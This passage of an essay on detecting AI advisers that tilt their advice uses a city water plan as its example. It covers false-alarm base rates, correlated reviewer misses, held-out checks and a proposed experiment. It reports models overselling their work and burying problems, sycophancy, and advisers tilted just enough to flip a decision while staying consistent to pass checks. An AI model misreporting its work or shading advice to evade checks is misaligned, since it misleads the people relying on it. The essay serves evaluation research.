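Testers can also copy the faults that models already show. The author of Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes what happened when he gave long, hard-to-check tasks to two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They often oversold their work and played down its problems. He suspects that training rewarded these habits, and doesn't think the models were sabotaging the work intentionally. Each habit suggests a flaw to plant in the water plan:

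| Behaviour | Planted flaw |
|---|---|
| Skipping the difficult part of a task and claiming to have finished | The plan claims to cover all climate scenarios but omits long droughts |
| Mentioning a serious problem only in passing | A note on page 60 gives the plant's success rate under lower demand as "a possible limitation" |
| Making an excuse for unfinished work | The adviser leaves the leak survey for "future work", although the city asked for it now |
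| Presenting weak work as thorough | A long list of completed steps hides that the demand model fits only five years of readings |

The author also found that AI reviewers missed much more cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for. The tester should therefore run each check with and without a description of the flaw. The tester should also compare each check with a direct question, because an elaborate check that catches no more than the question does isn't worth the extra effort. When the author asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't.

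### How many alarms are true

Even a fairly strong check gives mostly false alarms if tilted advice is rare. Suppose 1% of recommendations are tilted, and a check catches 60% of them but also fails 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Tilted | Not tilted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the check | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Pass the check | 4 | 891 | 895 |

Only 6 of the 105 alarms, or about 6%, are for tilted advice. A pass lowers the probability of a tilt from 1% to about 0.45%, which is mildly reassuring. If 20% of recommendations were tilted, the same check would give 120 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 60% would be true. Nobody knows the actual share of tilted advice, so a user can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be true from the check's rates alone.

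A false alarm about a tilt can still point to a real fault, such as an honest slip in arithmetic. Others point to no fault at all, especially when the check depends on the meaning of words. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three language models using 36 relations, such as the rule that paraphrasing the input shouldn't change the answer. The models broke the relations 18% of the time on average. The researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that between 0% and 70% of failures were false, depending on the relation and the task.

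If 1% of advice is tilted, the check's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6% for half the alarms to be true. The city could instead apply a second check to the 105 recommendations that failed the first. If the second check has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it leaves 3.6 true alarms and 9.9 false ones on average, so 27% are true. But the city then catches only 3.6 of the 10 tilted plans, rather than 6.

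Repeating the same check won't have this effect if it makes the same errors each time. The original study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reran failed tests ten times. About 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, but so did 23% of the false alarms. A badly designed comparison gives the same wrong result every time, so the city needs a different kind of check to confirm an alarm.

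### Why many checks can miss the same flaw

If three checks each catch 60% of flawed recommendations and miss them independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all miss the same ones, together they catch only 60%. The real figure depends on how much the misses overlap, so the tester has to run all the checks on the same cases to measure the overlap.

Litvak's results show that reviewers' misses can be far from independent. He lists scores for eleven reviewers, which missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 0.00015, and only about one such benchmark in 65 would have included an error that they all missed. In Litvak's benchmark, all eleven missed the same seven errors. Combining different reviewers still helped a lot, since together they caught 93 errors and the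 best one alone caught only 71, but running the same model three times found nothing new.

A consistent bias can also pass the betting test, the rewordings and the questions about budgets, so ten more checks of this type would add little. The city would gain more from one anchor on demand, or from a question that removes the adviser's reason to exaggerate.

### Keeping some checks out of training

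Suppose 60 out of 100 tilted advisers fail a check, and their developers train them until all 100 pass. The training may have removed the tilts, or it may have taught the advisers to hide them. The check gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show which happened. The developers need another check that wasn't used in the training.

One of Africa and Mani's consistency training methods teaches a model to process a question in the same way whether or not the user has suggested a wrong answer. In models they had already made sycophantic, this raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average instead of lowering it. These models often gave sycophantic answers even without the suggestion, so the training spread the fault to more situations. Training a model on selected answers of its own raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in a basic model but hardly changed it in a version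 with ordinary assistant training. The harm therefore depends on how the model behaves before consistency training starts.

A check held back from training should be of a different kind from the checks used in training. New rewordings of a training question are a poor test for a model that has learned to ignore wording. Swapping the companies' names in the question is a better test if training included nothing similar.

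Developers can also weaken a held-back check without training on it, by testing several versions of a model and releasing one that passes. Suppose a tilted model has a 60% chance of failing the check, and a company builds five tilted versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. An outside tester should therefore keep the check and record every attempt.

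Publishing the test cases has a similar drawback. Litvak accepts that his errors are no longer useful as a test once released, but he published them so that others could copy the method with new papers. A city could instead describe its types of check openly and keep the actual questions secret.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured how often the checks in the earlier sections catch a capable adviser that tilts its advice and tries to stay consistent. An experiment could measure this with simulated cities. The experimenters would write the rules for population, weather and water use, so they could calculate the right forecast from the file the adviser sees and know which plan was better without waiting twenty years.

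The tilts should come in several sizes. In the water plan, the honest forecast is 0.40 and the recommendation changes at 0.50:

| Tilt | Stated probability of high demand | Recommended plan | City's loss in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Leak repair | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Leak repair | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.51 | Desalination | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | Desalination | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | Desalination | 0.05 |

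A tilt of 0.11 does as much harm as one of 0.40 but is much harder to find. The formula for detecting a tilt from outcomes shows that exposing a tilt of 0.11 takes about 126 independent outcomes, compared with 38 for a tilt of 0.20. A clever adviser would use the smallest tilt that changes the decision, so each case should include a tilt of that size.

The same model would then advise under four sets of instructions:

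| Adviser | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Honest | Give the best advice |
| Honest and careful | Give the best advice and keep all answers consistent |
| Tilted | Get the city to choose desalination, using a tilt of the stated size |
| Tilted and careful | Do the same, keep all answers consistent, and study a description of the checks |

The honest and careful adviser shows whether the instruction to be consistent changes the results by itself. Comparing the two tilted advisers shows how much of a check's strength depends on the adviser being careless. The experimenters should also plant some gross errors, such as a plan that spends twice its budget. If the budget check misses that plan, they have set something up wrongly.

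Every check would run on every case, with the same limit on the number of questions, and the people running the checks wouldn't know which advisers were honest. The experimenters would use separate practice cases to set each check's threshold, so that all had the same false-alarm rate. They could then compare detection rates fairly and see which checks missed the same tilts. They should leave one check out of the description they give the careful adviser, to see whether keeping it secret helps.

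The experiment would need many cases. With 100 tilted plans of one size, a measured detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About 500 honest plans, with no alarms on any of them, are needed to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.6%.

An adviser instructed to tilt its advice may behave differently from one that favours the plant for its own reasons. The instructed adviser might refuse, hint at the instruction in its answers, or exaggerate clumsily. The experimenters should therefore repeat the test with models trained to favour desalination, mixing ordinary conversation into the training data so that the models behave normally on other subjects. If the trained advisers pass the checks more often than the instructed ones, the first results made the checks look stronger than they are.
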